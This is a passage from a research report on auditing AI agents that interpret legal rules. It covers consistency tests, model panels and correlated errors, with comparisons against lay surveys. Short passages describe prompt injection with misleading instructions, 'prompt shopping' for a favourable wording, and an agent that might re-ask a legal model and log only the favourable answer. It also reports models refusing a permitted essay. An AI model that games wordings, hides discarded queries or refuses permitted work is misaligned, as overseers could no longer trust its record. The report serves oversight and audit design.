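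Choi measured how the relative probability of the two possible answers varied. A wide spread does not always mean that the model's answer changed often. A drop from 95 to 70 percent for "covered" leaves the answer the same, while a drop from 52 to 48 percent changes it. Purushothama and colleagues also point out that some of the paraphrases altered the wording substantially. Some of the variation may therefore be a proper response to a different question.

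Purushothama and colleagues instead used nine fixed question forms to ask about each of 138 short disputes based on real insurance policies. In one dispute, a policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and a minor accident damages the driver's GPS navigator. Some forms asked whether the policyholder was covered, with the choice worded as "yes or no" or "no or yes", or asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered. Others asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or to choose between two options in either order.

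They put these questions to 15 models, for 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. All nine forms of the question produced the same verdict in only 9 combinations, 5 of which involved GPT-4.

Requiring all nine forms to agree is a severe test, and it understates GPT-4's consistency. At least seven of the nine forms agreed on 125 of the 138 disputes. Some forms were also awkwardly worded. Asking "do you disagree with the following statement" produced 21 percent of all minority verdicts, while the plain yes-or-no question produced 3 percent. People also struggle to answer whether they disagree that John is not covered, and a delivery agent will rarely face such a question.

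Even without the four most troublesome forms, the verdicts were unanimous on only 33 percent of items, so contorted wording does not explain all the disagreement. Adding "not" to the statement that Llama 70B had to agree with shifted the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points in the basic version of the model and 46 in the version trained to follow instructions. Statutes are full of negations and exceptions, so a model that mishandles "not" in a question may also mishandle it in an ordinance.

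The scoring method may have inflated the variation in these results. Purushothama and colleagues took each verdict from the probabilities of the first word of the answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue from tests outside law that sensitivity to wording may come more from how researchers score answers than from the models. The variation fell substantially when a language model graded the answers. But Purushothama and colleagues compared their scoring with verdicts extracted by hand from the written output, and judged their own method more robust.

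All these models are old. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested models from 2024, and Purushothama and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-2 from 2019. Purushothama and colleagues mostly chose models with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, to test a federal judge's argument that exposure to enormous amounts of text equips models to identify what words ordinarily mean. A company deploying an agent today would use a much stronger model. In a follow-up, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, though its verdicts still did not match those of lay people well.

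### Newer models

Models from 2026 are much more consistent on contract questions, though they vary a lot. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used real confidentiality agreements, each paired with the same seventeen statements, such as one about whether the recipient may copy information. The model had to decide whether the contract supports, contradicts or does not mention each statement. Thirty contracts gave 510 verdicts. The researchers sent each request twice in identical form and once with the statements in a different order.

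| Model | Verdicts changed on an unchanged repeat (of 510) | Verdicts changed after reordering (of 510) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 (0.8%) | 4 (0.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 (2.9%) | 29 (5.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 (2.7%) | 30 (5.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 (3.1%) | 30 (5.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 (6.5%) | 37 (7.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 (4.9%) | 42 (8.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 (5.5%) | 44 (8.6%) |
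| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0 | 51 (10.0%) |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0 | 83 (16.3%) |

GPT-6 Astra changed fewer than 1% of its verdicts. It ran with a high reasoning setting, while Luna and the two Qwen models did not reason before answering, so the table does not show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. Astra cost about 9 cents per contract, roughly sixty times as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

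An auditor needs to do more than repeat the same request to test a model's consistency. The Qwen models never changed a verdict when the request stayed the same, so a repetition test would rank them as the most consistent models in the table. But they changed more of their verdicts than any other model did when the statements were reordered.

These flip rates look much better than the results from the split appeals, but the two studies are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues compared two runs, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme made twenty. Whether a contract mentions copying is also usually an easier question than one that divided a panel of judges. Running the 500 appeals questions on current models would show how much models have improved.

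Repeating an unchanged request also provides a baseline for the other tests. In a separate experiment on 30 contracts, Zhang and colleagues tested one statement per contract in several request layouts, running each layout three times. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for the verdict on that statement last instead of first, 14 of 90 paired verdicts changed. Unchanged repeats altered only 2 of 90 verdicts in one layout and 6 of 90 in the other, and 12 of the 14 changes went from right to wrong, so the order probably did affect Haiku. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the same switch changed 10 verdicts, but unchanged repeats altered 5 in one layout and 8 in the other, so most of the effect could be noise. An experiment that swaps the legal rule needs the same kind of baseline.

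Accuracy scores can hide this inconsistency. Between two other layouts, Terra changed 7 of its 90 verdicts but still got 75 right. Three of the changes corrected errors, three introduced new ones, and one replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer.

Text written to mislead the model is a more severe disturbance than reordering. Chen, Cai and colleagues had GPT-5.2 choose the applicable statutes in Chinese criminal cases. They then inserted material that should not have affected the answer, such as inapplicable statutes, invented authorities and instructions to reach a particular verdict. GPT-5.2's answer stayed the same only about 6 percent of the time. Adding a single wrong statute to the answer probably counted as a change, but the figure is still very low. On changes that should have altered the answer, such as turning an intentional act into a negligent one, GPT-5.2 scored 0.74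 out of 1 for change alignment.

Chen, Cai and colleagues also built a system in which GPT-5.2 proposes facts and statutes and a solver checks whether the statutes apply. The system raised change alignment to 0.84 and invariance to 26 percent, but misleading insertions still changed about three answers in four. A delivery agent reads web pages and messages that other people write, so a park audit should include a customer's note that falsely claims a court has exempted robots.

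### How many pairs are enough

A short test can easily miss a real problem. If the agent's true flip rate is 5 percent, the chance that *n* independent pairs all show no flip is 0.95ⁿ. With 20 pairs, the agent would get a perfect score about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one flip, the auditor needs 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05. Solving for *n* gives

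*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

so the auditor needs 59 pairs. If the true flip rate is 1 percent, the same calculation gives 299.

A flip rate of 5 percent can matter a great deal when an agent makes many decisions. Suppose the agent decides the park question from scratch 300 times a day, and each run has a small chance *q* of producing the less common verdict. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them produces that verdict, which happens with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). If this probability is 0.05, *q* is about 2.6 percent, so about eight robots a day would take a different route from the rest with no legal basis for the difference.

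The same arithmetic applies to Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who made twenty calls per question. If a model gives its rarer answer once in fifty runs, all twenty calls would return the more common answer about two thirds of the time. Their percentages therefore probably understate the share of questions that can produce both answers.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs about the same legal question usually are not. Fifty-nine rewordings of the park question reveal little about how the agent reads a permit rule. For a similar reason, Zhang and colleagues use the contract rather than the individual verdict as the unit when they estimate uncertainty. An overseer who wants a flip rate for the agent's legal work in general should test many rules with a few pairs each.

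### Consistent answers can be wrong

An agent that concluded "not a vehicle" about everything would pass every repetition and invariance test. Some of the older models that Purushothama and colleagues tested came close. On the plain yes-or-no question, 6 of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, including three that did so for all 138.

Adding "not" to the question exposes a model that merely repeats "yes", because "yes" now means the opposite verdict. To detect a model that always reaches the same verdict, the auditor instead needs a directional test, such as the delivery truck example.

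*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) asked people and language models to predict what a contract would provide from the rest of its text. As a directional check, the researchers redrafted the contracts to reverse their direction. They also told models that the contract was missing because of a user error and asked them to infer the answer anyway. For some contracts, general expectations were enough, presumably because those deals followed industry norms. An agent could similarly give a consistent and sensible answer about the park because cities commonly ban vehicles from parks, without relying on the wording of this city's ordinance.

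Even a model that responds to the facts can repeat a mistake. In the 30-contract experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict in all twelve runs on 28 contracts, and 6 of those verdicts were wrong, meaning that they differed from existing human labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was consistent on 25 contracts, and 1 of those verdicts was wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the right legal interpretation may be unclear in some cases.

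Majority voting does not solve this problem, because every vote repeats the error. Zhang and colleagues tested voting over three identical requests with four models. It cost three times as much and changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction, too little to distinguish from no effect.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) ask separately whether language models are reliable when used to interpret law and whether the methods for using them measure what they are supposed to measure. A low flip rate is evidence of reliability, but it does not establish that the agent's steady verdict matches what a court would hold or what residents understand by "vehicle".

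### When the law itself is unclear

Some flips may reflect real doubt about the law. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had decided the same case both ways. The expert found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight given to competing arguments. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", which reasonable judges can disagree about.

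The federal judge Kevin Newsom asked models what "physically restrained" means and got differing answers. In an opinion quoted by Techdirt, he wrote that the differences "initially spooked" him but came to seem unremarkable.

Even if the overseer accepts any reasonable reading, the agent should not act on whichever verdict a single run happens to produce. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recount that the Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge who had settled a child custody dispute with a coin toss, though presumably both outcomes had reasonable arguments behind them. The overseer could instruct the agent to run a doubtful question several times and, if the verdicts differ, take the cautious route or ask a person. The cautious route would delay the robot by ten minutes.

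However, an agent may waver on a question that a lawyer could answer immediately, so an overseer should not assume that an unstable verdict means the law is unclear. If ambiguity were the main cause of instability, the same questions should have unsettled all three models in the study of split appeals. Only 24 of the 500 questions did. That is about twice as many as chance would produce, but most of the instability was peculiar to one model.

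### Shopping for a wording

Sensitivity to wording also allows what Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the outcome rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer. The sample-size calculation shows how few attempts this could take. If each rewording has an independent 5 percent chance of changing the verdict, a company that tries 59 wordings has a 95 percent chance of finding one that lets its robots into the park. It could then build that wording into the agent's instructions, and the agent might apply it with perfect consistency.

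The agent could do the same thing without anyone planning it. If it consults a separate legal research model and an order is running late, it might ask again after an unfavorable answer and log only the favorable one. The log should therefore record every legal query the agent makes, including those whose answers it discards.

An auditor determined to fail the agent could also shop for wordings, rephrasing the question until a verdict flips and then reporting only that pair. To prevent this, the overseer should fix the questions and the acceptable flip rate before the test and publish all the results. *Contract MadLibs*, a post by profhoffman, suggests a similar arrangement for lawsuits over contracts. One side runs the contract through a model and discloses the model, version, prompt and settings, and the other side runs its own queries. In an audit, the developer could disclose the exact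 wording the agent uses in the field, and the auditor could test it against rewordings the developer has not seen.

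## Agreement across several models

An agent can give the same verdict on every wording the auditor tries and still misread the ordinance. The auditor can look for such mistakes with a model panel, in which several AI models each receive the same legal text and facts, and the auditor compares their verdicts. If the agent sent the robot through the park but all five models on the panel would keep it out, the auditor has reason to examine that trip. If the five models split, the auditor can send the question to a lawyer.

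A panel of models can review thousands of log entries overnight, but it saves the lawyer time only if the models disagree on the questions that need a lawyer and agree on the rest. Disagreement is a fairly good warning that a question needs a lawyer, but agreement is less reassuring because models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Measuring a split

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, use a panel of models to represent the "reasonable interpreters" of a rule. They count a way of interpreting a rule as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has legal or practical support, and does not contradict itself. If interpreters who use such methods reach different verdicts on a case, the rule is probably unclear for that case.

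They measure disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same verdict and rises as the verdicts spread out. If *p*(*y*) is the share of the panel that gives verdict *y*, the entropy in bits is

*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*).

Five models that answer yes or no can split in three ways:

- 5–0 gives 0 bits.
- 4–1 gives −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits.
- 3–2 gives −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits.

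On a panel of five models, a single dissenter raises the entropy to 0.72 bits, out of a maximum of 1, which makes averages hard to interpret. An average of 0.72 could mean that one model dissented on every question, or that the panel split three to two on about three quarters of the questions and agreed on the rest. An auditor should therefore report the vote counts too.

### Five models and 56 rules

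He and colleagues took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and reworded them as commands. One requires a response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Their panel consisted of two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama, all open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model judged whether an AI's replies in real conversations with users complied with a rule. The panel applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations, then the five most divisive to 5,000.

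For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations tested. The panel disagreed 94 percent of the time on whether a reply "clearly" recognized a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and 86 percent of the time on whether it indicated a desire solely for humanity's benefit. Disagreement was much less common on other rules, such as the one on respecting freedom of thought and expression, which split the panel in 21 percent of conversations.

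Some of the disagreement probably arose because the models had to answer yes or no, even when a rule had little to do with the conversation. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, one model might find that the reply breaks the equality rule because it never mentions equality, while another might find that it complies because nothing in it is unfair. An auditor who asks a panel of models about the park ordinance should let them answer that the rule does not apply.

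These rules are also much vaguer than most statutes. The park ordinance, for example, names a place, an object and a forbidden act. A panel would probably agree more often about "vehicle" than about "humanity's benefit", so the rates He and colleagues found are a poor guide to how often a panel would disagree about statutes. The five models they tested are also far weaker than current ones.

Other evidence also suggests that disagreement between models points to badly written rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models requests that set one value against another, such as following instructions against giving sound business advice. They checked five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. When the five responded very differently, all of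 them broke the Spec in 9.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent when they responded alike. In the cases the researchers examined, some of the Spec's principles conflicted and others were open to several interpretations. But three other models decided what counted as a breach, so the figures depend on how those models interpreted the Spec.

### Prescribing an interpretive method

An overseer might try to reduce splits on the panel by telling every model how to interpret the rule. He and colleagues tested twelve such instructions. One, called "Narrow", resembles textualism, another, called "Broad", resembles purposivism, and the other ten come from canons of construction.

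Without instructions, the models tended towards broad readings. The researchers took cases in which the Narrow and Broad instructions led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict matched the one it gave without instructions. On average, all five models matched Broad more often, although most matched Narrow more often on a few rules. In the park question, if every model starts from the ordinance's purpose, the panel may agree about the robot because of that shared habit, even though a textualist judge would disagree.

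The table shows the average entropy for the five most divisive rules, first with no instruction and then with the most and least helpful instructions.

| What the reply must do | No instruction | Lowest with an instruction | Highest with an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
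| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most instructions helped, but none worked best for every rule. For example, the canon that mentioning some things excludes others produced the lowest entropy for the equality and human-control rules but the highest for the rule about assumptions.

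The instructions may not account for the whole effect. The prompts that contained them also included a warning that many rules have ambiguities a judge must resolve, which was missing from the prompt without an instruction. That warning could have changed the verdicts by itself. A fairer comparison would include it in both kinds of prompt.

Narrowing the set of permitted strategies can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that in theory it never should. Suppose ten of twelve strategies let the robot into the park and two keep it out. The entropy is then 0.65 bits. If the overseer permits only one strategy from each side, it rises to 1 bit. To reduce disagreement reliably, the overseer has to choose strategies that lead to the same verdict, and should have a legal reason for choosing them.

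### Rewriting the rule

He and his colleagues also tried changing the rules themselves. They simulated twelve interpreters by giving a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, each of the twelve instructions in turn, and chose the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most. A smaller model then proposed new wordings. In one version, it wrote ten at a time and the researchers kept the one that caused the least disagreement. In another, they trained the smaller model with rewards for agreement and for staying close to the original text.

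The best rewrites nearly eliminated the disagreement. On 5,000 new conversations, entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 bits to 0.02–0.10 bits. For example, a rule that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became a rule that it must not "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03.

Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a lawyer probably would. The rewrite made the rule easier to apply by replacing a duty to speak against torture with a duty not to promote it. For example, a reply that contains only a soup recipe clearly obeys the new rule, but it is doubtful whether it obeys the old one.

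The method without a reward for small edits departed further from the original meaning. It turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but their agreement doesn't show that the reply follows the original rule.

An overseer cannot amend a city ordinance, but could use this approach to draft guidance for the agent, such as "treat any wheeled delivery robot as a vehicle". A lawyer should check that the guidance follows from the ordinance, because a low entropy score means only that interpreters apply the guidance the same way.

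### What five votes are worth

The usual argument for voting assumes that voters make mistakes independently. If five independent models are each right 80 percent of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94.

All five would be wrong together on only about one question in 3,000, so a unanimous panel would be almost certainly right.

But models are not independent. They learn from much of the same text, which probably includes the same articles about vehicles in parks. Correlated error is the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes. Statisticians summarize its effect as the number of independent votes that would carry as much information. For *n* models with an average error correlation of *ρ*, that number is

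*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

With five models and a correlation of 0.6, this gives 5/3.4, or about 1.5 votes. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, because the number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is about 1.7.

Suppose five models' errors have a correlation of 0.6 because the models all give the same answer on 60 percent of questions and err independently on the rest. If each model is right 80 percent of the time on both sets of questions, the majority is right about 86 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent if all errors were independent. The correlation harms unanimous verdicts more, making about one in six wrong instead of one in a thousand.

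Two studies measured these correlations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight models with leading commercial ones.

| Panel | Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
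| The same nine models (Kohli) | Which of two answers is better? | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Five small open models, two prompt styles each (Hossain and colleagues) | Which of two answers is better? | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | The same answers | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six commercial and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | The same answers | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

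The three leading models were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found the same pattern in a study of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

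Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions, so a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that models make similar mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this and still found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. An overseer should therefore exclude the agent's underlying model, and closely related models, from the panel that checks the agent.

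Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. If a model scores 92 percent and the key is wrong on a few percent of questions, a good part of the model's apparent errors could be correct answers, and other strong models would give the same answers. Kohli's key for the sentence task was the majority view of 100 people, so an "error" there may be a minority reading. A minority reading would still matter to an overseer who uses ordinary meaning as the standard.

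In Kohli's sentence task, the panel's verdict was right 90.9 percent of the time when all nine models agreed and 63.1 percent when they did not. If people had reviewed every question that split the panel, they would have seen about 251 of its 280 errors, but they would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 questions. They would have missed the other 29 errors because all nine models agreed on those questions.

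Panels do help with some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a study of choosing the best of several attempts at a problem, reports that agreement across models worked better on all seven benchmarks than asking a single model to check the attempts. It also usually beat taking one model's most frequent answer, by 20 percentage points on one set of competition mathematics problems. These problems have definite answers, and there are many ways to get a mathematics problem wrong, so models that agree on a number are often right. A yes-or-no question about the robot has only one wrong answer, so any two models that get it wrong will agree.

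None of the correlations in the table comes from interpreting statutes. An overseer could measure the correlation for a particular panel by testing it on questions that courts have already decided, preferably ones decided after the models' training ended. Kohli's estimate stabilized after about 200 questions. This check is not possible for rules that have never reached a court.

### Different prompts, companies and roles

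Changing the prompt does not seem to make the models less alike. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' word choice more random, but the nine models were still worth between 2.1 and 2.2 votes. Asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were no more correlated between models given the same prompt style than between models given different styles.

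Using models from different companies helps little. In Kohli's sentence task, the most correlated pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model. Among the commercial models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within one company. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to the researchers' expectation, a checker from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the first judge. A second stage helped most when its errors differed from the first judge's, which happened when one model was reluctant to reach a verdict and the other was decisive.

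Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between commercial and small open models. But the mixed panel in the table was slightly less accurate than the three leading models, despite having almost three times as many effective votes. On a second set of questions, where the leading models did worse, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3 percent against 68.0. A model's independence is useful only if its answers are also informative, since random guesses would be independent too.

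There is less evidence about assigning opposing roles, such as telling one model to argue for the city and another for the company. He and colleagues tried something similar by giving one model, Qwen2.5-32B, twelve different instructions, but this was a poor substitute for a panel of five models. Of the 56 rules, the equality rule caused the most disagreement among the five models but the least across the twelve instructions. The rules on torture and freedom of thought were among the most divisive across the instructions and among the least divisive for the five models. A single model playing several roles can therefore miss a disagreement that a second model would reveal.

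Assigning models opposing roles may still help find arguments. A model prompted to defend the company might flag that the ordinance forbids a "person" to operate a vehicle, and a lawyer can assess that point regardless of how many models flag it. But the overseer should not count the two models' answers as two independent votes.

### An ambiguous rule or a weak model

When the models on a panel disagree, the ordinance may be unclear, or one of the models may have misread it. An unclear rule needs a lawyer's opinion or a cautious policy, while a model that misreads clear rules should be removed from the panel.

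In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) ran invariance tests that can expose a weak model even when the rule is ambiguous. They wrote twelve criteria for judging counseling conversations, in Korean and English, and phrased each in four ways. The plain and negated versions meant the same as each other, and so did the versions with a condition and with an exception.

Six inexpensive models changed their verdicts between equivalent versions in 11 to 15 percent of cases on average. On short test cases with Korean criteria, the rate ranged from 3.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 24.3 percent for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude wrote the criteria, which may have given Claude models an advantage. No person checked the criteria before the test, so some pairs may not have been fully equivalent.

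The odds that the models disagreed with each other were also 5.6 times as high for negated, conditional and exception clauses as for plain ones. A panel of models may therefore disagree about a clear exemption because some of them misread its grammar.

Reading the models' reasons will not always expose the mistake. One criterion was, in effect, that the counselor must not end without summarizing. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counselor had summarized but returned the verdict "violated", so an auditor who read only the explanation would have expected the opposite verdict.

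Other differences in the study look more like real disagreements about interpretation, of the kind a textualist and a purposivist might have. In 36 cases, a client only hinted at the fact that would trigger an exception. The models applied the criterion literally in 43 to 92 percent of their verdicts. With Korean criteria, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 78 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 50 percent, although both were fairly consistent across equivalent wordings.

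Stronger models also disagree about interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Spec, and any two of them agreed only 68 to 77 percent of the time. The researchers attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the Spec rather than to mistakes. In one case, the judges differed on whether an educational explanation of how banks assess loans needed a warning that it was not professional financial advice.

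Suppose, then, that a panel splits three to two on the delivery robot. The auditor can take several steps before calling a lawyer:

- Repeat and reword the question for each model, and set aside any model whose own verdict keeps changing.
- Ask about cases with obvious answers, such as a delivery truck or a person on foot. A model that gets these wrong has not earned a say about the robot.
- Tell every model to use the same interpretive method. If they all ban the robot under a textualist instruction and all allow it under a purposivist one, the split comes from the choice of method, which the overseer has to settle.
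- Add a definition to the ordinance, such as "'vehicle' includes any wheeled device that carries goods". If the split disappears, the original word probably caused it. If some models still let the robot in, they are probably misreading the text.

Replacing weak models with stronger ones is a less reliable test. If the disagreement disappears, the stronger models may have interpreted the ordinance better, or they may share a tendency that hides a real ambiguity. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how models give unqualified answers to contested legal questions. One model answered that installing a trampoline counts as landscaping and gave a tidy explanation, but under other prompts it answered just as firmly that it doesn't. A judge would normally compare the competing definitions before choosing one. Because a bare yes or no hides any doubt, the auditor should ask each panel member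 for the best argument against its verdict and the probability that a court would disagree.

These steps start only when the panel disagrees, so they miss questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. For example, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models they tested refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the researchers read the Spec as requiring the models to present any point of view on request. To catch such errors, an overseer also has to send people a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

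## Comparison with lay speakers and lawyers

When an overseer sends a model panel's unanimous verdicts to people for checking, the choice of people depends on the standard. A panel of residents is the natural choice if the standard is ordinary meaning, but the overseer needs lawyers if it is a predicted ruling or a range of reasonable readings. Residents and lawyers sometimes disagree, and neither group is unanimous, so even an agent that reads the law well will not match everyone.

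### Asking residents about the robot

Researchers have surveyed people about the word "vehicle" and about rules like the park ban. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), the law professor Kevin Tobia asked some people to judge whether various objects were vehicles from their own sense of the word, and others to judge from a dictionary definition or from examples of how people use it. Neither the definition nor the examples reliably led to the same verdicts as people's own sense of the word. People given the definition tended to count more objects as vehicles, and people given the examples tended to count fewer. An agent instructed to consult dictionaries first may therefore keep more things out of the park than residents would.

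Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida, in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), asked whether people use a rule's text or its purpose to decide if someone has broken it. People used both, but gave the text more weight. Purpose had more influence when conditions encouraged quick judgments, while careful analysis pushed people towards the text.

The auditor's choice of question can therefore change the result. A resident might agree that the robot is a vehicle but deny that the ordinance forbids its trip, because it endangers nobody. Asking "Is this a vehicle?" would show only how residents understand the word. The agent has to decide whether the ordinance forbids the trip, so the auditor should ask residents that question and give them the same text and facts that the agent had.

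The number of people also matters. In a Supreme Court argument that Purushothama and colleagues quote, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people gives an answer, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If 60 percent of a sample of 30 people say the ordinance forbids the trip, the margin of error is about 17.5 points either way. The true share could be anywhere from 42 to 78 percent, so the auditor can't tell which side has the majority. With 100 people, the margin is just under 10 points, which is just small enough to rule out an even split. A margin of 5 points requires about 370 people.

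For *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) paid 500 people an average of $12.57 an hour to answer 25 legal questions, which took them under seven minutes. That is about $1.40 per person, or $700 in all before the recruitment platform's fees. At that price, an overseer could afford to survey people about every word that the agent interprets often, but not about every trip.

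The formula accounts only for random sampling error. If a panel recruited from an online platform interprets a particular city's ordinance, the panel may differ from the city's residents in ways that a larger sample will not fix.

### How closely models match lay verdicts

Purushothama and colleagues tested question forms on 138 insurance disputes that people had already judged. In an earlier study, about 1,340 native English speakers in the United States had said whether the policy covered the loss or chosen "can't decide". Each dispute received about 30 answers, and the majority favored coverage in 84 of the 138 disputes.

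For each dispute, the researchers calculated how strongly a model leaned towards coverage:

Δ = P(covered) − P(not covered),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Δ runs from −1 to 1. If a model mirrored the public perfectly, the share of people answering "covered" would be 0.5 + 0.5Δ.

GPT-4 came closest to people's answers when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Its Δ accounted for 60 percent of the variation in those answers across the disputes (*R*² = 0.60). The version of Llama 70B trained to follow instructions reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27.

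GPT-4 was also overconfident as a predictor of public opinion. The line that best fits its results has a slope of 0.26 instead of 0.5. On that line, a little over 80 percent of people answered "covered" when GPT-4 was almost certain that the policy covered the loss, and about 30 percent still did when it was almost certain that the policy did not.

The researchers then used Δ to predict which side had the majority. GPT-4 got 83 percent of the disputes right, compared with 61 percent for a rule that always predicts "covered". They chose the cutoff for Δ by looking at the human answers, which inflates GPT-4's score. But 30 answers are too few to identify the majority reliably when opinion is close. If 60 percent of the public favors coverage, a random sample of 30 will show a majority against it about one time in ten. Some of GPT-4's 23 or so misses may therefore be errors in the survey.

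GPT-4 differed from people by more than sampling error can explain in the case of Belinda, a sculptor who filled an upstairs bathtub with paint. The tub cracked, and the paint ruined her walls. Her policy covered damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4's output strongly favored coverage, with a Δ of 0.85, but only 17 percent of people favored it.

People presumably noticed that paint is not water. GPT-4 may have missed this because its prompt asked how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", and a bathtub fits that phrase well. Purushothama and colleagues added that line for the models, so the people and GPT-4 answered slightly different questions. An auditor could cause the same kind of mismatch by asking the agent about "vehicle" when the difficulty lies in "operate".

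Purushothama and colleagues report that Eric Martínez got a similar number from disputes that courts had already decided. GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 percent of the questions, and on 83 percent of those with a clear lay majority. Martínez concluded that models can track lay consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues think judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and does not reliably show when it is wrong.

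A model may be accurate enough for an auditor to use in choosing which of ten thousand log entries to show to residents, but too inaccurate to rely on when certifying that a particular trip was lawful.

### Newer models and the spread of opinion

The follow-up by Petersen and colleagues showed that GPT-5's verdicts, though stable under rewording, still differed from those of lay people. Patel and colleagues studied many more models and suggest one reason for such gaps. They asked 26 models from six companies what amount would be legally reasonable for 25 things, such as the length of a traffic stop, and sampled each model twenty times per question. About half of their 500 human participants answered the same questions, and the rest gave the ideal amount instead.

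The models' typical answers usually fell within the human range. They were significantly higher or lower than people's answers on 19 of the 25 questions, but the difference was extreme on only four. The table shows some of the questions where the answers differed. Its last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen person's, with ties split evenly.

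| Reasonable amount of | People's median | Models' median | Chance the model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for a police traffic stop | 12 | 15 | 66% |
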